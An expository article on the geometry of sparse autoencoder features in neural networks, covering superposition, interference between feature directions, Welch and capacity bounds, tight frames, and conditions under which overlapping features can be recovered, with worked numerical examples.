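# The Geometry of Sparse Autoencoder Features: Clustering, Interference and Intrinsic Dimension

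## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and which geometry is meant

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Many of the directions have a recognisable meaning. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script, and examples from vision models that respond to barbers or to the shadows of dogs. The geometry of sparse autoencoder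 features concerns the angles between these directions, the groups they form, and whether several of them together trace out a curve or a surface.

### Activations as sums of directions

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A vision model does the same for every patch of an image. The vector's length, m, is the number of dimensions of the layer. Its individual entries, called neurons, are poor units of meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models rarely match one clean property of the input, and that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

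Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that sparse autoencoders rely on, holds that an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. The vector wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the coefficient fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero for most inputs. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the sum at the token "Canada" might include vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The activation vector has to be linear in the feature values, but the feature values can depend on the text in any nonlinear way.

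*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines the hypothesis by three conditions. The number of features n is much larger than m, any two feature directions are close to perpendicular, and at most k coefficients are nonzero at once, with k far below n. The conditions depend on one another because a simple linear readout can detect one feature among many only if the other active directions contribute little to the readout, which requires small overlaps and few active features.

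Researchers disagree about how far real networks obey the hypothesis, partly because the claim is imprecise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which two language models place on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is simply not one of the linear features. The survey recommends that every claim specify its model, layer, feature and data. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, for example, researchers' first choice of labels missed a linear feature. Linear classifiers reading the model's activations told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier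 reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

The hypothesis is ambiguous in a second way. Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it combines the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add to one another and grow in proportion to their intensity. A circular representation of the weekdays contradicts only the first claim. Olah thinks the second matters far more, because researchers could adapt most interpretability work to features with several dimensions, but would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features did not add.

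An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent n features, with n greater than m, when few features are active at once, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. This arrangement is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; when each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes,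 each neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap.

For large language models, the argument for a very large n is indirect. Olah, for example, starts from a dictionary of 13 million directions for Claude, which had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and each neighbourhood presumably has a hundred or more such places. By this reasoning, Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had entries. The argument is rough and assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature.

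### Encoder, decoder and loss

Recovering the directions wᵢ from activations alone is an inverse problem, because we observe only their sums. Classical sparse coding fits a dictionary and searches for the best sparse coefficients for each activation vector by repeated optimisation. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one pass through a single layer. This takes little compute, but it may return worse coefficients than the search would. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this shortfall the amortization gap.

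The standard design, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out, has two equations:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent, and the encoder matrix E has one row per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so z is a list of non-negative latent activations. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent. Column i, written vᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ for each unit of its activation. Together the columns form the dictionary, which normally has many more columns than the layer has dimensions. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Every decoder direction has length one, a convention that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) traces to the sparse coding work of the 1990s. Without it, training could reduce a penalty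 on z without changing the reconstruction, by halving the latent activations and doubling the columns.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the latent activations) multiplied by a constant λ, and it favors codes with few active latents. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

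Later designs keep the linear decoder and change how the encoder chooses its active latents, or what it must reconstruct.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the baseline just described; it controls L0 only indirectly, through λ, and it biases all active latents towards zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero, which fixes L0 directly and makes the penalty unnecessary.
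- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that one input may use many latents and another few; at an L0 of 32 it reconstructed activations of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did, according to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).
- JumpReLU lets a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, usually a separate learned one for each latent, and otherwise outputs zero.
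- Matryoshka autoencoders train nested opening portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so the early latents cannot leave general features to later, more specialised ones.

Whether a latent is active depends on the values of the other latents under TopK and BatchTopK, but not under JumpReLU. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) took an autoencoder trained with TopK and replaced the TopK with JumpReLU after training, so that each latent could be computed independently.

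### A worked example

In this example, the layer has m = 2 and the dictionary has three unit-length directions: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₃ = (−0.8, −0.6). The offsets are zero, the encoder rows are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.8, −0.6), and the activation vector is x = (2.2, 1.6).

The inner products of the three encoder rows with x are 1, 2 and −2.72. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, giving z = (1, 2, 0), so only latents 1 and 2 are active. The decoder returns 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which equals x exactly.

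Infinitely many other codes also reconstruct x perfectly, because the three directions lie in a plane; (1.7, 3.5, 2) is one example. The sparsity term favors the two-latent code, whose activations sum to 3 rather than 7.2. However, this L1 penalty also biases the activations toward zero. With λ = 0.32, the code with the lowest loss is (0.9, 1.9, 0), which reconstructs x as (2.04, 1.52). Its loss is 0.928, against 0.96 for the exact code, so even an ideal encoder under this loss would reconstruct x slightly wrong. Under a TopK rule with k = 1, the best reconstruction is 2.6v₂, with a squared error of 0.64.

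The angles between the directions explain much of this behaviour. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and for vectors of length one it is simply the inner product. The Gram matrix, DᵀD, collects the inner products of all pairs:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
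|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| v₂ | 0.6 | 1 | −0.96 |
| v₃ | −0.8 | −0.96 | 1 |

Reading the activation of latent 1 by taking the inner product of x with v₁ gives 2.2, although the true value is 1. The extra 1.2, called interference, is the activation of latent 2 multiplied by the overlap of 0.6. The encoder row (1, −0.75) avoids this interference because it is perpendicular to v₂. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the Gram matrix of the directions from the matrix of inner products between readout vectors and directions. The two are equal only when each readout vector equals its direction. The Gram matrix in the table is also not invertible, which is true for any dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues test for superposition by checking whether the Gram matrix of the network's own feature directions is non-invertible.

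The encoder also has a geometry, given by the regions where its latents fire. Latent 2 in the example fires wherever the second coordinate of x is positive, which is one side of a straight line. Hindupur and colleagues show that ReLU and JumpReLU latents always divide the space with a flat boundary like this one, while TopK latents divide it by angle. An autoencoder therefore most easily finds features whose arrangement suits its encoder, and two architectures trained on the same network can find different features.

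### Latents and features

Sparse autoencoders are trained in the hope that their latents will match the network's features, but a low loss does not establish that they do. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input, which could reconstruct everything by covering the space densely with latents, without finding any structure. In a less artificial experiment, cited by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

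The size of a dictionary also doesn't show how many features a network has, because the researcher chooses that size before training. Some latents never fire. In one dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Others probably partly duplicate one another. The release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, warn that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. An angle between two decoder directions is therefore a fact about the dictionary, and treating it as a fact about the network requires further argument.

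### Three objects under one name

Researchers use "feature geometry" for at least three different things.

One geometry is the cloud of decoder directions, which has one unit vector per latent. The Gram matrix of these vectors determines the cloud up to rotation or reflection, but contains no information about how often a latent fires.

Another is the cloud of activation vectors, with one point for each token the network processes. This cloud exists before anyone trains an autoencoder, and common inputs contribute more points to it than rare ones.

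The last is the pattern of which latents fire together, recorded as a table of counts. *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), builds such a table by running 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b with an autoencoder of about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 41. It counts two latents as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens. Because the counts contain no positions or angles, the paper can group latents by co-occurrence and then check whether those in the same group also have similar decoder directions.

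In the small example, the same dictionary, with its overlap of 0.6, can produce different arrangements of activation vectors. If latents 1 and 2 never fire on the same token, and latent 3 only fires alone, the activation vectors lie on three rays from the origin. If latents 1 and 2 often fire together, in varying proportions, the activation vectors fill the wedge between v₁ and v₂. Conversely, the same table of co-firing is compatible with any set of angles between the dictionary vectors.

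In practice the three geometries are not independent, because the autoencoder learns its directions from the activation cloud under a loss that depends on which latents fire together. When latents that co-occur also point in similar directions, the cause may be the network, the training objective, or both. This uncertainty affects all three questions that the geometry raises. How much must directions overlap when they outnumber the dimensions, and how much interference does the overlap cause? Why do the directions of related features form groups? And how many dimensions does a single feature need, if the days of the week form a circle?

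## Interference: how much feature directions must overlap

When features outnumber dimensions, the smallest possible overlap between their directions depends only on the number of features n and the number of dimensions m. For dictionaries of realistic size, it is about 0.02. The harm from this overlap depends on how many features are active at once and how a decoder turns the activation vector back into feature values.

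### A definition with two conditions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give superposition a formal definition. Let the activation vector be x = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, and fix a tolerance ε, such as 0.05. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
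- Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning one function from x to estimates f̂₁, …, f̂ₙ, reads every feature in the set with a score Rᵢ² of at least 1 − ε.

The score compares the decoder's average squared error with the variance of the feature:

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's average value.

Under this definition, perpendicular directions do not interfere, even if they are rotated away from the neuron axes, as w₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and w₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) are. If the feature values are 2 and 1, then x = (0.4, 2.2), and its inner products with w₁ and w₂ are exactly 2 and 1, so neither feature affects the other's reading even though both use the same neurons. The definition uses inner products between directions because rotating all the directions together leaves these products unchanged.

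The recoverability condition excludes codes that lose information. Suppose a one-dimensional layer stores two independent on/off features, each adding 1 to the activation x when on. When x = 1, exactly one feature is on, but x is the same whichever one it is, so no decoder can score above 1/2 on either feature.

Two slightly tilted directions in a plane satisfy the definition, so it does not require n to exceed m. Shi and colleagues therefore add the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by m. A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than dimensions.

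### Signal and cross-talk

To read feature i linearly, take the inner product of x with a readout vector rᵢ:

rᵢ·x = (rᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

The first term on the right is the signal, and the sum is the interference, or cross-talk, from the other active features. A readout is called tied when rᵢ = wᵢ.

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use a tied readout followed by an offset and a ReLU:

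f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Without the ReLU, the networks do not store more features than they have dimensions, even when features are rare. In a comparison with 20 features and five dimensions, a network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the others.

The ReLU makes a difference because it removes negative interference. If the only active feature has a negative overlap with feature i, the readout for feature i falls below zero, and the ReLU returns the correct value, zero. Negative interference therefore adds no error on inputs with one active feature, and these inputs account for most of the loss when features are rare enough. A slightly negative offset bᵢ also removes small positive interference. It shrinks the readouts of active features too, but the trained networks compensate with feature vectors longer than one.

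### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer stores them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, so x = f₁ − f₂. The ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(x) and f₂ as ReLU(−x). The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + x/2. With p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give these results:

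| f₁, f₂ | Probability | x | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the input looks empty. Its average squared error for each feature is therefore p², and the variance of the feature is p(1 − p), which gives

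R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and 0.990 at p = 0.01. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The linear estimate is wrong on every row. It reads an active feature at about half strength and gives a false reading of about −0.45 whenever the other feature is on. Making the features rarer does not help, because the errors and the variance shrink in proportion, leaving R² at exactly 1/2 for every p. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score from a linear classifier does not show that a feature is missing from a layer, since a nonlinear decoder may still read it accurately.

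Storing both features in opposite directions gives a total error of 2p², or 0.005 in the example. If the layer stores only f₁ and always outputs zero for f₂, the error is p, or 0.05. A fairer alternative outputs the average value of f₂ instead of zero, which lowers the error to p(1 − p). Storing both then has the lower error only when p is below 1/3.

Elhage and colleagues tested this choice by training ten networks per setting to represent two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the fraction of inputs on which a feature was active from 1 down to 0.01. The networks represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. Calculating the loss directly for the three arrangements gave similar boundaries.

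### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane can stand at 120° to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Three unit vectors spaced 120° apart in a plane have pairwise inner products of −1/2. Suppose they represent three features whose values are never negative, and the decoder estimates each feature by taking the inner product with its direction and applying a ReLU with no offset. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the estimates (t, 0, 0) are exact. The same holds for the other two features by symmetry, so two dimensions can represent three features without error if no more than one is active at a time.

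If features 1 and 2 are both active with value t, each subtracts t/2 from the other's readout. The estimates are (t/2, t/2, 0), which identify the right features but at half their strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, its estimate drops to zero. A better decoder could correct these errors, because no other pair of active features produces the same point in the plane.

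When all three features are active with equal value, their directions sum to zero, so x = 0. No decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves x unchanged. This ambiguity remains even though the overlaps are as small as possible for three directions in a plane. Which features a decoder can recover therefore depends on which combinations of features occur, as well as on how much their directions overlap.

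### The least possible overlap

To find how small the overlaps can be for any n and m, let W be the matrix whose columns are n unit vectors, and let G = WᵀW be their Gram matrix.

1. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the eigenvalues of G sum to n.
2. W has m rows, so at most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The squared entries of G have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues. For m numbers that add up to n, the sum of squares is smallest when each equals n/m, and it is then n²/m.
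4. The diagonal contributes n to this sum. The overlaps must supply the rest.

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

The sum counts each pair twice. For the three directions in a plane, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the six overlaps of 1/4 also add up to 1.5. For a regular pentagon, the bound and the total are both 7.5. Sets of directions that reach the minimum are called unit-norm tight frames. They cover the space evenly, meaning that any unit vector's squared inner products with the n directions add up to n/m.

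Dividing the bound by the n(n − 1) terms gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be below the square root of that average, which gives the Welch bound on the coherence μ:

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that directions reach this bound only if they form a tight frame and all pairs have the same absolute cosine. For real vectors, this requires n to be at most m(m + 1)/2. Even then, such a set may not exist. For five directions in three dimensions, the bound is 0.408, but the lowest achievable coherence is 0.447.

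Many public dictionaries are trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B, which has m = 2304. The Welch bound is √(14,080 / (2304 × 16,383)), or about 0.019, for a dictionary of n = 16,384 directions, and about 0.020 for 65,536. Quadrupling the dictionary barely raises the bound, which stays below 1/√m (about 0.021 here) for any n.

Random directions come close to this ideal on average. The typical cosine between two random unit vectors is about 1/√m, again 0.021. A perfect arrangement of 16,384 directions would have only 14% less total squared overlap than a random one, and with 65,536 directions the difference falls to 3.5%. The largest overlap between random directions is much higher, roughly 0.12 in the smaller dictionary, because it is the most extreme of about 134 million cosines.

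These figures give a baseline for real dictionaries, because the bounds apply directly to decoder directions of length one. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5, their overlap must come from the network's representation or the autoencoder's training, not from a shortage of dimensions.

Overlaps of 0.02 can add up. If 40 other features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps the readout vector by 0.021, the interference reaches 0.84 when all the contributions have the same sign. When the signs are random, its typical size is √40 × 0.021, or about 0.13.

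Overlaps cause error in a linear decoder even when the directions are arranged perfectly. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance σ², the total squared error of a tied linear readout is at least σ²n(n − m)/m. Shi and colleagues show that freely chosen readout vectors can lower it to σ²(n − m), but no further. For a tight frame, the best readout vectors are the feature directions multiplied by m/n, so they reduce the interference only by shrinking the signal by the same factor. This factor is the 1/2 in the two-feature example.

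The average R² of a linear decoder on such features therefore cannot exceed m/n, which is 0.14 for 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions. The score is so low partly because a rare feature has little variance, and small false readings on the many inputs where it is absent can add up to more error than that variance.

### Capacity: features with a fraction of a dimension

The total overlap does not show how a layer divides its space among the features. For that, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study the same quantity under the name of capacity:

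Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, meaning it has a whole dimension to itself. Overlap with other features lowers its capacity. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so the average capacity of 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions is at most about 0.14.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important and equally rare features with 30 dimensions. As they varied the rarity, the capacities clustered at particular fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

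| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Cosines with the other features | Capacity | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 twice | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 three times | 3/4 | 0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 2/5 | 0.61 |

The first three shapes reach the Welch bound. The pentagon has the smallest possible total overlap but exceeds the Welch bound, because no five directions in a plane can have the same absolute cosine between every pair. Another cluster, at 3/8, corresponds to eight features in three dimensions, arranged as a cube with one face twisted. Opposite pairs were stable over a wide range of feature rarity.

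Such shapes resemble the solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. This is because, if the features have equal importance and length one, the part of the loss due to inputs with one active feature depends only on how the points are spread over the sphere. The networks also combined shapes. A triangular bipyramid, with five features in three dimensions, consists of a triangle and an opposite pair in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one do not interfere with features in the other. The average capacity is 3/5, but in the networks the features in the triangle had a capacity of 2/3 each and those in the pair had 1/2.

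Scherlis and colleagues explain why capacity is often all or nothing. The loss falls fastest when extra capacity goes to the feature that would reduce it most. A very important feature therefore gets a full dimension first, an unimportant one gets none, and features share dimensions only where their marginal gains are equal. In their own toy model, which squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU, sharing dimensions lowers the loss only when the feature values have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, and it rises as a feature becomes rarer. For a feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

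### Eigenspaces and tight frames

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, study how the full set of features must be arranged when the capacities add up to exactly m. Their main tool is the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator. F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix. For each of these eigenvalues λ, the eigenspace of F (the set of directions that F stretches by the factor λ) corresponds to the Gram matrix's eigenspace for the same λ. Unlike the Gram matrix, F does not change when the features are reordered.

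Their illustration puts "rock", "paper" and "scissors" at the corners of a triangle in the horizontal plane, and "heads" and "tails" at opposite ends of the vertical axis, which gives the same bipyramid as before. F stretches the horizontal plane by 3/2 and the vertical axis by 2, so each group of features occupies its own eigenspace. A feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue of its eigenspace, which is 2/3 for each of the three game features and 1/2 for each of the two coin features. The five capacities sum to 3, the number of dimensions.

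The theorem states that if the capacities sum to m, then every feature direction lies within a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame there. The proof shows that wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ is an upper bound on each feature's capacity and that these bounds sum to m. If the capacities also sum to m, every feature must reach its bound. A feature spread over eigenspaces with different eigenvalues always has a capacity less than its bound, so no feature can be spread in this way.

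To check the premise, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, varying how often the features were absent, from 0% to 99% of the time. The capacities summed to approximately m throughout, though the match was less exact for very rare features, some of which spread over several eigenspaces.

Scherlis and colleagues proved much of the theorem in 2022, showing that a layer with full total capacity splits into perpendicular blocks, each evenly covered by its features. The 2026 theory adds a way to identify particular shapes from the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix. It also measures, for any weight matrix, what fraction of each feature's squared length falls in each eigenspace. This measurement can miss some divisions between blocks. For example, perpendicular pairs of opposite unit-length features all have eigenvalue 2, so they appear as one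 eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues verified the full use of capacity only in toy models, so it remains unknown whether each feature in a large network lies in a single eigenspace.

### Where the simple picture applies

The overlap bounds hold for any set of unit vectors, but the neat shapes come from networks trained on sparse, independent features. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly specific to their model and describe them as almost "too elegant to be true". The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, for example, puts all features that share dimensions into one large block, whereas the ReLU model forms many small blocks.

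Differences between features also distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and varied how often one of them was active. When it became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs of opposite directions.

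Correlation between features is a more serious problem for the standard account, because interference between correlated features may not be harmful. Prieto and colleagues point out that this account treats interference as noise for the ReLU to remove, which suits sparse, uncorrelated features. When features tend to occur together, however, the overlap between their directions can help reconstruct them.

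## When overlapping features can be recovered

Recovering overlapping features involves two problems. One is to read the feature values f₁, …, fₙ from an activation vector when the directions w₁, …, wₙ are known. The other is to find the directions from activations alone. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives strong guarantees for reading the values. But as *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out, these guarantees assume the directions are known, which is unrealistic for a neural network. A sparse autoencoder has to solve both problems at once, and the guarantees for finding directions are much weaker.

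### Reading the values when the directions are known

Of the infinitely many codes that produce x exactly, basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. By a classical result of Donoho and Elad (2003), it finds the true code whenever the number of active features k satisfies

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

where μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the same condition in the form μ < 1/(2k − 1).

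A short argument shows why no other code is equally sparse:

1. Suppose two codes with at most k active features each produce the same x. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the corresponding directions, weighted by those entries, add up to zero.
2. The Gram matrix of these 2k directions has ones on its diagonal. The other entries in each row have absolute values of at most μ, so they add up to at most (2k − 1)μ.
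3. If this total is below 1, the diagonal dominates every row, which makes the matrix invertible. The directions are then linearly independent, so the difference must be zero and the two codes are the same.

The Welch bound for 16,384 directions in 2304 dimensions is about 0.0193. At that value the condition becomes k < 26.4, so even with a perfect arrangement, recovery is guaranteed only when at most 26 features are active. The Gemma dictionary that Li, Michaud and colleagues used to count co-occurrences has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 are active at once (its L0).

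The limit is lower for realistic dictionaries. The same number of random directions has a coherence of roughly 0.12, which lowers the limit to four active features. If even one pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, the limit for the whole dictionary falls to one.

### Why a failed guarantee is not a failed recovery

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It measures overlap in the whole dictionary by the pair of features that overlaps most, and it has to cover every set of k features with every combination of signs, including the combination that makes all the overlaps add up.

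The classical coherence condition can understate how many active features are recoverable, as the three directions at 120° in a plane show. Their coherence is 1/2, so the condition guarantees recovery of only one active feature. Take x = 2w₁ + w₂. Because the three directions sum to zero, every exact code has the form (2 + c, 1 + c, c) for some c. If the values cannot be negative, c must be at least 0, and the sum of the values is smallest at c = 0, which gives the true code (2, 1, 0). Recovery therefore succeeds with two active features. If negative values are allowed, basis pursuit returns (1, 0, −1), whose absolute values add up to 2 instead of 3, and recovery fails. The classical condition has to cover signed codes like this one, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder are never negative.

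A less pessimistic guarantee is based on groups of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if every sufficiently sparse code f keeps nearly the same length when the dictionary maps it to x. Random directions have this property with high probability once the number of dimensions m reaches a constant times k log(n/k), and basis pursuit then recovers every code with k active features exactly. For k = 41 and n = 16,384, k log(n/k) is about 246, so a layer of 2304 dimensions is large enough if the constant is at most about nine. This makes recovery plausible, but the theorem applies to a trained network only if its directions have the property, and Shi and colleagues stress that this needs checking.

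### One linear readout needs more dimensions

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each activation vector, but a later layer of a network, or a linear classifier, has only one pass. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, in which one fixed readout vector per feature recovers its value.

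They ask how many dimensions a layer needs if every readout must be accurate to within ε on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The answer grows roughly with k², compared with k for sparse optimisation:

| Decoder | Requirement | Dimensions, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | error below ε on every k-sparse input | at least (k²/log k)·log(n/k); k² log n is enough |
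| Sparse optimisation | exact recovery of every k-sparse input | k log(n/k) is enough |

The upper bound for linear readouts comes from a construction with random directions. If all overlaps are below ε/k, k active features cannot cause more than ε of interference. A set of n random directions achieves overlaps this small in about k² log n/ε² dimensions. Since n appears only in a logarithm, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

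The lower bound must hold for every choice of feature directions and readout vectors. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank, but the matrix of inner products between readout vectors and feature directions has rank at most m. If m is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k. There are enough of these pairs that some readout vector must overlap this strongly with 2k features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and activating those k features raises the error above ε. The bound assumes that n is much larger than k. For k = 41 and ε = 0.5, it applies only when there are at least about 1.4 million features.

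Garg and colleagues also show that readability barely constrains the angles between feature directions, because it only requires each readout vector to have a small dot product with the other features' directions. In an extreme case, adding one long vector to every feature direction makes the directions almost parallel. If a different long vector, perpendicular to the first, is added to every readout vector, the readouts still work because the two additions barely affect the dot products between readout vectors and feature directions. This is no longer possible if all feature directions and readout vectors have lengths close to one. The encoder rows of a sparse autoencoder have no such restriction, so two latents can be easy to tell apart even if their decoder directions overlap.

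The k² requirement is again a worst case, because it covers every possible set of active features. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that about k log n dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on a fixed set.

A rough calculation for the Gemma-sized example is consistent with this. With 41 of 16,384 random directions active at strength 1, the interference is again typically about 0.13. If a readout above 0.5 counts as active, the decoder will usually find all 41 features and report one or two false ones. The threshold removes the small false readings that cause a purely linear decoder's low R².

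### The amortization gap

A standard encoder adds only an offset and a ReLU to a linear readout. According to Garg and colleagues, such additions do not significantly raise the number of features the encoder can access in the worst case. A one-pass encoder can therefore miss codes that an iterative solver would find.

The three directions in a plane again give a small example. For x = 2w₁ + w₂, the inner products with the three directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. A tied ReLU encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0) and misses feature 2 entirely. Matching pursuit, a classical iterative solver, repeatedly finds the direction that best matches the unexplained part of x, adds the match to that latent and subtracts it from x. With non-negative steps, its code develops as follows:

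(1.5, 0, 0) → (1.5, 0.75, 0) → (1.875, 0.75, 0) → (1.875, 0.9375, 0) → …

It approaches the true code (2, 1, 0), because each correction to one latent reveals what the other should explain.

Better encoder weights would not solve the problem. To read feature 1 correctly when it appears with either feature 2 or feature 3, the encoder row for latent 1 must be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

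*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version. If two or more features can be active at once, and their directions satisfy the restricted isometry property in m dimensions, where m is smaller than the number of features, then no encoder of this form can recover all sparse codes. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, and a function applied to each output separately cannot make up for the missing dimensions. The theorem concerns all possible sparse codes, so an encoder may still do well on the feature combinations that a network produces.

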